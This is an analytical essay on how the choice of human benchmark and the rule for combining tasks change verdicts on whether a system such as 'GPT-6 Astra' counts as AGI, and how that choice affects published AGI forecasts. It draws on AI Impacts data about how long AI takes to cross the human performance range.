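The length of task an AI can handle also depends on how reliably it must succeed. Huxiu reports that this length falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The article attributes these figures to Astra, but 12 hours matches METR's published result for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so they probably belong to that model. Even so, the drop shows why a 50 per cent time horizon doesn't establish that an AI could do a job with tasks of that length, since an employee who failed half their assignments would not keep the job.

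Resistance to scams is harder to assess. Todd's example was an AI managing a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it, and there seems to be no newer test that compares Astra with people at this. The shop's case doesn't show how Astra would respond to a scam. The shop's manager approved leave too readily and may have been easy to persuade, but the employees were only asking for a day off.

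Learning from experience is the item with the best support. Todd estimated that models could learn only within a context (the material a model can take into account at once) of about a week. According to Diario TI, the Forrester analysts who call Astra an AGI concede that the learning they observed stayed within a single session. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra invented a compact notation for tracking the state of a game and planning its moves. A person would still remember such a notation days later, but Huxiu says Astra discarded it afterwards and could not build on it in the next task.

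Todd considers the reply that the underlying intelligence is already there and only needs the right software around it. He answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, and that if nobody has built the software yet, we don't yet have AGI. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support the reply, since Astra scored far higher with the harness that preserved its reasoning. But that harness preserves reasoning only within one game, and doesn't enable the system to learn from a month of work.

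### Eighteen verdicts

The table applies six thresholds to Astra under three combination rules. It counts only cognitive tasks, and "most" means more than half. "Not measurable" means that the necessary scores, for people or for Astra, have not been published. An asterisk marks an inference from the evidence rather than a published verdict.

| Threshold | Every task | Most tasks | Average score |
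|---|---|---|---|
| Composite best human | **Not met.** In October Hassabis still expected AGI to take two to three years | **Not measurable.** No record exists of the best human score across a broad set of tasks | **Not met\*.** On a scale with a maximum, nothing makes up for a zero in lasting memory |
| Skilled adults, 90th percentile | **Not met\*.** Astra misses the 50th percentile on some tasks, so it misses this too | **Not measurable.** No published score ranks Astra among experts across occupations | **Not measurable.** Same reason |
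| Skilled adults, 50th percentile | **Not met\*.** Practitioners go on learning their job for years | **Not measurable.** OpenAI published no GDPval result at Astra's launch | **Not measurable.** The 70.9% of GDPval comparisons won or tied that OpenAI reported in December 2025 was for an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Typical adult | **Not met\*.** Astra does not learn from one week to the next | **Met\* at a computer.** GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and mathematics, and Astra beats the average tester at new games | **Not measurable.** Nobody has published Astra's total on the ten abilities, or a typical adult's |
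| One given person | **Not met\*** against anyone who learns from week to week | **Met\*** for most people, on tasks at a computer | **Not measurable.** No one person has taken all the same tests |
| Least able adults | **Not met\*.** A woman with a severe learning disability can learn a routine over months and keep it | **Met\*** on written tests; **not measurable** for tasks at home | **Met\*.** Strength in mathematics and writing outweighs the rest |

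Every cell in the first column is negative. Under the strict rule, Astra fails whether the threshold is Einstein, a typical adult, or a woman who needs daily care. Five of the six verdicts depend mainly on Astra's lack of lasting memory. Several sources agree that it has this limitation, including one that calls Astra an AGI. But nobody has published Astra's results on memory tests like those of Hendrycks and colleagues, and a system that kept good notes might pass a version that allowed notes.

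Astra might still meet the strict rule if it were compared with a person who has severe amnesia. That person might form almost no new conscious memories, so Astra's forgetfulness would matter less. Astra would still have to match everything else the person can do, such as recognising a room from a new angle or noticing when a visitor is lying. People with severe amnesia also often get better at a skill from one day to the next without remembering the practice, and Astra would have to match that too. There is not enough evidence to say whether it would, so "not met" in the table applies only to comparisons with people who can learn in the ordinary way.

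The average-score column depends heavily on the scale. The composite best human would score about 100 on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues. A system that scored zero for memory storage could reach 90 at most, so it could not match that person however good it was at mathematics. If the scale had no maximum, and a machine scored a thousand times as high as a person for reading a thousand times as fast, its speed could make up for any weakness in the other abilities.

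A typical adult's average score is much easier to match. GPT-5 fell 43 points short of 100, and only 10 of those points were for memory storage. A successor could earn the other 33 and reach 90 while still retaining nothing from one day to the next. If typical adults would score about 75, that system would exceed this threshold by 15 points and count as an AGI.

The choice of human matters most in the middle column. Astra probably matches a typical adult on most tasks at a computer, but how it compares with skilled adults is unknown. Scores such as 59.3 per cent on office tasks don't show this, because a median office worker might score 50 or 90 on the same tasks. A GDPval result would help more than another mathematics score. On that test, GPT-5.2 Thinking already did at least as well as the experts in about seven comparisons out of ten, so Astra may well match a typical professional on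 such tasks, though they leave out much of what a job involves.

### What the disagreements are about

Musk and LeCun disagree mainly about which tasks count, so asking them to agree on a human first would not help. LeCun compares machines with a 17-year-old and an eight-year-old, which are not demanding standards, but he includes driving and household skills. If driving and robotics were excluded as physical tasks, neither example would count against Musk's claim. LeCun would probably reject that exclusion, since he thinks physical competence is an important part of intelligence.

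Huang and Marcus disagree about how to weigh performance across tasks. In the spring, Huang accepted one spectacular success as sufficient, while Marcus wants evidence across many areas. Todd is stricter still and withholds the AGI label if a system has a few weaknesses that almost no human has. All three could accept the same scores for Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis, in contrast, disagree about the human level AGI requires. Agüera y Arcas requires a wide range of abilities but no particular level of skill, so he could conclude in 2023 that AGI existed. Hassabis requires the achievements of the best humans in every field, so he can deny that a much more capable system qualifies. Chen and his co-authors, comparing language models with individual people, had also concluded by February 2026 that AGI existed. A better benchmark would not reconcile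 these positions.

Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, compares it with himself. He told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do on his own, only faster. The given-person rule reverses this comparison and requires the system to do everything Goertzel can. Astra could also meet that requirement, in which case the two would be equals apart from speed. Goertzel's other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, does count against it under the rule.

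Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, adds a condition about resources. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than us, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better than we do. Taken literally, this sets the threshold above every human. It would be fairer to ask for human learning from a human amount of reading, a test that people would pass and present systems would presumably fail.

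### When the verdict was worth money

For a time, a verdict on AGI could have changed payments between OpenAI and Microsoft, which has backed OpenAI since 2019. On 28 October 2025 the two companies agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified the claim, with the payments spread over a longer period (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026).

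OpenAI therefore stood to gain revenue from a low threshold, and Microsoft from a high one. Scientific American asked how the panel would decide when a machine had reached human-level intelligence, and the answer could have been worth a great deal. A panel that applied the every-task rule would have rejected Astra whichever human it chose as the standard. A panel that required the level of a typical adult on most computer tasks might well have accepted it. A panel that followed OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", would probably have needed to compare Astra with skilled adults. The scores for that comparison are missing, so the panel might have had to commission the tests itself.

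*OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, in The Decoder, confirms that the AGI clause is gone from the companies' agreement. On 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged (Willison), but they replaced the arrangement on 27 April. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 (Microsoft, 2026). Tech Trenches quotes the new condition that these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

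Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after that change. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had good reason to demand that OpenAI say which humans Astra had outperformed, and at what. Under the April terms, OpenAI can call Astra an AGI without affecting what it owes Microsoft, so neither company has to decide which human sets the threshold.

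## How long AI takes to pass from the weakest to the best human

The choice of human makes little difference to a forecast if AI passes all the candidates in quick succession. If a system matched Eve in March and Einstein in April, forecasters could use roughly the same date for every threshold. But if AI takes 30 years to get from the weakest human to the best, two forecasters who agree about everything AI will do can still give dates for AGI up to 30 years apart, because they chose different humans as the threshold.

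### The "village idiot" and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thought that the human range was narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and a lot of empty space to the right. He argues that Einstein seems far above ordinary people only because we deal only with other humans. The village idiot and Einstein have the same parts in their brains, and the distance between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

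The essay gives no dates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the picture into a sequence in his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Amara transcript). He said AI needs many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimp, and more again to reach the village idiot. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten," a leading theoretical physicist. Bostrom was more careful in his book *Superintelligence*. In a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) notes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky on the small gap but does not rule out a slow rise.

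Critics reply that in many fields the median practitioner is nearer to a beginner than to the best. In chess, this can be measured with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, the average player at 1500, and Magnus Carlsen at 2882, the highest rating any human has reached. The average player is about 700 points above the beginner and 1,382 below Carlsen. By the Elo formula, the average player would score about 98 per cent against the beginner and about one point in 2,850 games against Carlsen.

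AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds looser evidence from other fields. In one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. These comparisons may understate the human range because they leave out everyone who never entered the field. But they measure output, and an AI that matches a person who writes ten times as many papers may not be ten times as hard to build.

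AI Impacts also disputes the inference that AI will pass quickly from the weakest to the best human because human brains are similar. Each generation is born with new harmful mutations, so people would differ in ability even if making a brain better were extremely difficult. In the same way, breaking a random part can make a machine worse even if the machine is hard to improve. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI has long been more capable than a dead person, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon overtake living people.

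This objection also limits what the critics can claim. If people would differ widely in any case, only the record of actual machines, not the differences between people, can show that AI will take long to pass them.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the weakest and best humans was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of "youthful idealism".

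Readers on a discussion forum then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One objected that the 2008 essay was about how much room there is above humans, and that nothing since had refuted it. The person who had raised the matter agreed, and apologised for having read Yudkowsky's reply as an admission about speed. Yudkowsky told him that his original reading was correct. Yudkowsky was conceding that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", not about the room above Einstein.

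He did not think the error was large. He put the distance at less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and added that AI had arguably reached the lower level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. Five years is still much longer than Bostrom's few moments, and two forecasts could differ by that much because they use different humans as the threshold.

Some defenders of the chart attribute the slower passage to how language models learn. They argue that training on human-written text quickly brings a model to roughly an ordinary human level because ordinary text is plentiful, but that going further is harder because there is far less text by geniuses. On this view, a system that learned in another way might still cross the range in weeks. If they are right, progress should slow once models reach the ordinary level. Others in the same discussion answered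 that measured trends, such as the length of task a model can complete, show no such slowdown.

### Forty-nine years in chess, three in image recognition

AI Impacts has tried to date the passage task by task.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a beginner | 2006: above the highest human rating | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956: a beginner | 1994: level with the world champion | 38 |
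| Go | Before 1987: a beginner | 2017: the best player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998: a beginner | 2018: a strong professional | About 20 |
| Detecting eye disease caused by diabetes | 1996: just below a specialist | 2016: about equal to a specialist | 20 |
| Recognising images | 2012: the median untrained person | 2015: a trained person | 3 |

Most of these dates depend on a judgement about which human to use. The chess period ends in 2006 because a program's rating then exceeded every human's. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. Ending the period in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years. The starting date comes from a graph, and AI Impacts could not find the graph's sources.

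If chess programs had improved at a constant rate of about 43 Elo points a year, they would have taken about 16 years to get from the beginner to the average player and another 32 to reach Carlsen's rating. A forecast of when they would match the best player would therefore have been about 32 years later than a forecast for the average player.

The end dates of the other passages are also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* counts the program Chinook as equal to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, based on a match that Tinsley left because of illness after six draws. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years, but that period ends with a win over a player who seems to have ranked 13th in that year's professional circuit. The program could also give commands faster than a person can, and a stricter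 test would have made it look weaker.

In Go, AI crossed the human range slowly overall but quickly at the end. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) finds that programs were better than beginners by 1987 but didn't surpass the best player until 2017. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recalls that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. To someone who began watching in 2015, this would have seemed to confirm Yudkowsky's view that AI passes through the human range quickly.

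The eye disease figures suggest the opposite, because they cover only a small part of the range. The 1996 program detected 88.4 per cent of diseased cases and cleared 83.5 per cent of healthy ones, while specialists averaged about 82 and 95 per cent. Google's 2016 program detected 97.5 per cent and cleared 93.4 per cent. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes this as about ten years of progress, but its dates are 20 years apart. Gaining 9 or 10 percentage points on each measure took about as long as going from the weakest to the best human in StarCraft.

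Image recognition is the exception, and its human levels are the least certain. The task is to name what a picture shows, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the lower level on five volunteers, who got between 74 and 89 per cent right, with a median of 81. It bases the upper level on one practised annotator, who got 94.9 per cent right. The best program of 2010 got 71.8 per cent right, slightly less than the weakest volunteer, and the best of 2012 got 84.7. Starting from the weakest volunteer instead of the median could therefore lengthen the passage from three years to as many as five. Using a more talented annotator for the upper level would lengthen it further.

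The sample also favours tasks where AI crossed the human range slowly. AI Impacts admits that its best evidence comes from board games, and that it hasn't properly investigated arithmetic, where machines passed every human almost as soon as they worked. A reader of Alexander's essay, alexsloat, adds that people only stage contests between humans and computers when both have a chance. If a machine crosses the human range in a month, there may be no contest to record it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later attempt at the same measurements, ran into a different problem. On some tasks, researchers compare programs only with experts, so nobody can date when a program passed the weakest people.

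### Faster passages in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts made most of these measurements in 2020, before current language models existed. In more recent cases, AI seems to have passed from the weakest to the best human faster, although the evidence is patchier.

In mathematics, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 4 points out of 10 to GPT-4, a model from 2023. An ordinary adult would probably get a similar score. They gave all 10 points to GPT-5, which came out in 2025. That year, two systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a set of research-level problems. AI thus went from roughly ordinary to research-level mathematics in about three and a half years. Whether it has passed the best mathematician is still disputed, so it may not yet have covered the full human range.

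AI has progressed faster on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, even with its reasoning preserved between moves. By September, Astra had matched the median finisher under similar conditions, though it may still be behind the best human on each level.

Results on ConceptARC, an older set of abstract puzzles, show how easily a change in the human score can be mistaken for machine progress. According to Wikipedia's *Progress in artificial intelligence*, people scored at least 91 per cent in every category in 2023, and GPT-4 scored about 60 per cent in most. In 2025 the best models scored above 77 per cent, and researchers reported that people scored only 73 per cent. The models had improved, but the human score had also fallen, presumably not because people had become worse at puzzles. The 2025 models would still have been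 well behind the 2023 human score.

Other passages, such as the one for lasting memory, have hardly begun.

### One standard deviation a year

A simple model shows how the speed of progress turns into differences between dates. Suppose that human ability at a task follows a bell curve, and that AI improves at a constant speed *v*, counted in standard deviations per year. Write *z* for a person's distance from the median in standard deviations. AI then gets from person 1 to person 2 in

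(*z*₂ − *z*₁) / *v* years

| Threshold | Distance from the median (*z*) | Years after the median, *v* = 1 | Years after the median, *v* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-11's cut-off for a severe learning disability | −4 | 4 years before | 16 years before |
| Median adult | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Best in a million | 4.75 | 4.75 | 19 |
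| Best of 6 billion adults | 6.3 | 6.3 | 25 |

For a skill that 2 per cent of adults have, the typical practitioner is at about the 99th percentile of adults. If AI improves by one standard deviation a year, setting the threshold at this person's level instead of the typical adult's delays AGI by 2.3 years. For a skill that half of adults have, the delay is only eight months.

AI takes about as long to get from the 99th percentile to the best in a million (2.4 years) as from the median to the 99th percentile (2.3 years). If its ability grew at a steady rate, its rank would rise from the 16th percentile to the 84th in two years but by less than 16 points in the next two, so someone who followed only the rank would wrongly conclude that progress had stalled.

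DeepMind announced in October 2019 that its StarCraft program could defeat 99.8 per cent of human players, according to Fortune (2019). If skill follows a bell curve, the program was 2.9 standard deviations above the median player. In a game with a million players, 2,000 people would still be better, and the best of them would be almost two standard deviations ahead of the program.

The model does not settle the dispute about the village idiot, because how long AI takes depends on *v*. At one standard deviation a day, AI would go from the median adult to the best of 6 billion in less than a week, which is roughly what Bostrom describes. The size of a standard deviation also depends on the reference population. If graduates vary half as much as adults in general, a machine that improves by one standard deviation a year among all adults improves by two a year among graduates.

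Rare skills don't follow a bell curve. Nearly all adults would score about zero at translating Finnish, so AI passes the weakest adult and the median adult at about the same time, and nearly all the delay comes between the median adult and the best one.

### Four tasks with different dates

The model treats ability as one quantity. Alexander suggests this may not be true of self-driving cars, which had spent years between the worst human drivers and the best. The cars were already better than people at split-second reactions and at not getting lost, but worse at coping with ice or animals on the road. Perhaps only their average performance was in the human range, and none of their individual skills were. The model doesn't work for a system with such uneven abilities, because the system would reach a given human level on a different date for each task.

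Suppose AI reaches the median human and the best human on the four tests from the table of five people in these years:

| | Median human | Best human | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2024 | 2026 | 2 |
| Writing | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |
| Learning a new game | 2027 | 2030 | 3 |
| Finding one's way in a building | 2033 | 2038 | 5 |

The date of AGI now depends on the combination rule as well as the human:

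| Rule | Median human | Best human | Delay from choosing the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four tasks | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year |
| Three of four tasks | 2027 | 2030 | 3 years |
| Every task | 2033 | 2038 | 5 years |

If a forecaster requires AI to pass three of the four tasks, setting the threshold at the best human instead of the median moves the forecast date for AGI three years later. Keeping the median human but requiring all four tasks moves it six years later.

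AI can reach a threshold set by the best human before one set by the median human if the two thresholds cover different tasks. For example, AI might match the best human at mathematics, writing and games in 2030, but not match the median human at every task until 2033. Between those dates, it would still be worse than most people at finding a room. This could not happen if ability fell on a single scale, because AI would always pass the median human first.

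If a rule requires AI to reach the threshold on *k* tasks, AI meets the rule on the date it reaches the threshold on its *k*th task. The choice of human affects that date more than the choice of rule does if AI passes slowly from the weakest to the best human on each task but starts on all the tasks at about the same time. It affects the date less than the rule does if AI passes quickly through that range on each task but starts on the tasks many years apart.

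The measured dates for draughts, chess, Go and image recognition show both effects. AI had reached the lower human level on three of the four tasks by 1987 and the top level on three by 2015, so if the threshold requires any three tasks, the choice of human changes the date by at least 28 years. If it requires all four, the choice changes the date by only five years, because AI didn't reach the lower level in image recognition until 2012 and had reached the top level in Go, the last of the four, by 2017. AI took more than 30 years to pass from the lower level to the top in each of draughts, chess and Go, but most of that time has no effect on the all-four date because AI still couldn't recognise images as well as an untrained volunteer.

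## What published forecasts assume about the human threshold

Published dates for human-level AI run from 2027 to the end of the century, and the earliest forecast doesn't specify a human standard. In October 2026 Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes the annual *State of AI Report*, ended his list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), notes that it comes without a definition. Benaich grades his predictions every year. He counted two of his ten predictions from 2025 as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check, so Agüera y Arcas could already mark it correct while Hassabis could use the same evidence to mark it wrong.

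### The human in each forecast

Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, has two questions about general AI, and both define it by a set of tests that one system must pass. In the question on "weakly general AI", the tests are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave it a median date of August 2028. The tests for the "first general AI system" are harder, and about 1,900 forecasters expected one in October 2032.

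The second date has hardly moved. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of July 2032 in August 2025, and a copy kept by Longterm Wiki showed September 2032 in March 2026, even though AI improved a great deal in between. The forecasters were also very unsure. In August 2025, the middle half of their combined forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041, more than three times the gap between the two questions' dates.

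Legg sets the threshold for minimal AGI at what most people can do, which is similar to the human standard in the first Metaculus question. He gives minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. Full AGI can't arrive before minimal AGI, because it includes all the same abilities.

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, says respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2042. The answers date from December 2024, and AI Impacts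 published them in September 2026. For the same question, the forecast year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

For each task, "human workers" presumably means the people who do it for a living, but the phrase doesn't specify whether a machine must be better than the typical worker or better than all of them. The price condition is clearer, and it is strict enough to exclude a machine that does every task perfectly but costs twice a human's wage.

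The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Its definition of AGI is the most precise in this group of forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

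This definition is also fixed to professionals' performance in 2025, so a lawyer who doubles her output in 2030 with new AI tools does not raise the threshold. However, a footnote to the same article describes the human standard as "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is far above the 90th percentile. In a profession of a million people whose skill follows a bell curve, AI that improved by one standard deviation a year would take about three and a half years to get from the 90th percentile to the top.

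The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones instead of one. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The human threshold here is a company's entire engineering staff, and the company compares the staff's total contribution with the AI's. An AI that wrote thousands of adequate programs while the staff wrote a hundred excellent ones might qualify, even if each engineer was better than the AI at something. Todd defines the milestone more strictly, as an AI that can do all of the company's coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

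Their higher milestone, top-human-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is close to the composite best human. In the discussion below the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader who had taken July 2029 from the charts as the median date asked whether an AI would by then be as good as an expert mechanical engineer at designing a machine with hundreds of parts, and was told it would. That median is presumably Kokotajlo's. Lifland's was January 2035 at the start of the year, and the update moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, which puts his at roughly mid-2033.

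The group has since moved its dates earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines in August. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes a November update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, is a different event from either milestone, but the subtitle suggests that the group now expects both milestones earlier than it did in April.

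Company leaders give short ranges instead of medians. Hassabis's estimate of two to three years from October 2026 would mean 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala cites it alongside a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said at Davos in January 2025 that he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years.

The table orders these forecasts roughly by how able the human is.

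| Forecast | Human | Tasks | Date | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Typical college-educated person | All of a set of tests | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Most people | Typical cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2025 |
| Amodei | Almost all humans | Almost all tasks | 2027 or 2028 | January 2025 |
| Portfolio, on the AI Impacts survey | "Human workers" | Every task, at lower cost | 2042 | December 2024 |
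| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, expert-dominating AI | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | About 2029 (Kokotajlo) or 2033 (Lifland) | April 2026 |
| Hassabis | The best human in every field | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |

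### The highest threshold has one of the earliest dates

The dates don't get later as the human threshold rises down the table, so the choice of human doesn't explain the differences between forecasts. Hassabis requires physics like Einstein's and music like Mozart's, and he expects both in 2028 or 2029. That is about the same date as the Metaculus forecast for a system that passes tests meant for a typical graduate. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have a lower threshold than Hassabis but a date two decades later.

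Much of the difference in dates is probably due to who is forecasting. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18. We would therefore expect earlier dates from Hassabis and Amodei than from a panel even if everyone used the same definition. Todd's comparison does not show that the leaders are right about AGI itself, because 18 months of progress on benchmarks is a poor test of a forecast about reproducing Einstein's discoveries.

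Two groups can also give different dates for identical criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money betting market with 23 traders, copies the criteria of the harder Metaculus question. Its expected date is in the first half of 2036, more than three years after any of the three Metaculus medians. Part of the gap arises because Manifold reports an average and Metaculus a median. A few forecasts of 2080 or later make an average years later but barely affect a median. The rest comes from who answered and perhaps when, since both questions use the same human threshold.

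The conditions attached to a date matter as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The year 2050 is the median only if that happens. Suppose one expert holds both of these median views. Her chance of AGI by 2050 is then

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. She reaches 50 per cent in the year for which the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The panel's conditional figures are 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so a straight line between the two gives 2057 or 2058. Anyone who quotes 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound about seven years more optimistic than this.

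Since August, AI Futures has set a condition that works in the other direction, assuming that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that they had not been clear about this before. Their earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of them had been assuming none. A forecaster who agreed with them about the technology but expected regulation would give a later date.

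### Several humans in one question

A single forecasting question can use several human standards. Metaculus has published resolution criteria, the conditions under which a question counts as having come true, for its question about the first general AI system. According to Manifold's copy of these criteria, the four tests are "all completable by at least some humans".

| Test | The human it implies |
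|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour conversation by text, images and sound with judges who are trying to expose the machine | A fluent adult |
| Answer exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% right in each and 90% on average | A specialist in each subject |
| Solve 90% of a set of programming problems of job-interview difficulty at the first attempt | A very good applicant for a programming job |
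| Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | A patient hobbyist |

"At least some humans" could pass each test, but probably nobody could pass all four. The exam questions alone rule out almost everyone. When the question set appeared, untrained online workers scored about 35 per cent. Its makers estimated that experts would score about 90 per cent, assuming strong candidates for each subject's own exam. Passing the exam, which is the second test, would therefore take a combination of specialists, while the first test needs only someone who can hold a conversation. The wording follows the pattern "for every task, some person", but on the exam that person has to be among the best instead of the worst.

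The question also combines results in two ways. A system must pass every test, but within the exam test a high score in one subject can offset a lower score in another, as long as no score falls below 75 per cent.

AI must pass all four tests, so the date depends on the last one it passes. That may well be the model car, the only test that needs a robot. If so, October 2032 is largely a forecast about robotics, which would help explain why the date did not change while language models improved so much. A forecaster who cares only about cognitive tasks should then expect AGI earlier than the Metaculus date.

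The easier Metaculus question is also inconsistent about which human sets the threshold. Its tests are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, but one requires a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

Another Metaculus question is about a Turing test alone, and it sets the human threshold as a percentile. The judges and the people competing with the AI are all experts on how AI systems fail, which makes the test hard to pass. But the AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of its human competitors. With five competitors, it has to seem more human than only the least convincing one. If the AI were indistinguishable from the five people, a judge who had to name the machine would pick it one time in six. The criteria let the AI pass even if half the judges pick it, three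 times as many.

AI Futures' definition of superintelligence contains two humans on purpose. The gap between the AI and the best humans has to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In chess, suppose the median professional is rated 2500. Carlsen's record of 2882 is 382 points higher, so a superintelligent player needs

2882 + 2 × 382 = 3646

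Replacing the median professional with the average player, rated about 1500, raises the required rating by 2,000 points, to 2882 + 2 × 1382 = 5646. Choosing a less able human usually lowers a threshold instead.

### The same people, several thresholds

Asking the same people about several thresholds removes differences between forecasters from the comparison. The news site Cybernews did this in October 2026 with 103 researchers who had published on AI or contributed to such work. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Only 5.9 per cent thought there was already a superintelligence, meaning a system considerably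 better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields.

Twenty-three researchers said AGI already existed and about six said superintelligence did, so about 17 placed present systems somewhere between a well-trained person and far above the best experts. A further 24.3 per cent expected AGI within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five, so the median respondent expected it in three to five years. For superintelligence, 20.6 per cent chose six to ten years and 12.7 per cent chose more than 25. The sample is small, and people who answer an online poll about AI risk may not be typical of the field. But both definitions cover a wide range of intellectual tasks, so they differ mainly in which human they use for comparison.

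Kokotajlo and Lifland also each forecast two milestones. Kokotajlo's median for expert-dominating AI is about one year after his median for the automated coder, and Lifland's is about three years after. Their medians differ by two years for the automated coder and by four for expert-dominating AI, so their disagreement about the higher milestone is larger than the gap either of them puts between the two milestones. The gap between milestones also overstates the effect of changing the human from an engineering staff to top experts, because the tasks change too, from writing software to doing almost everything.

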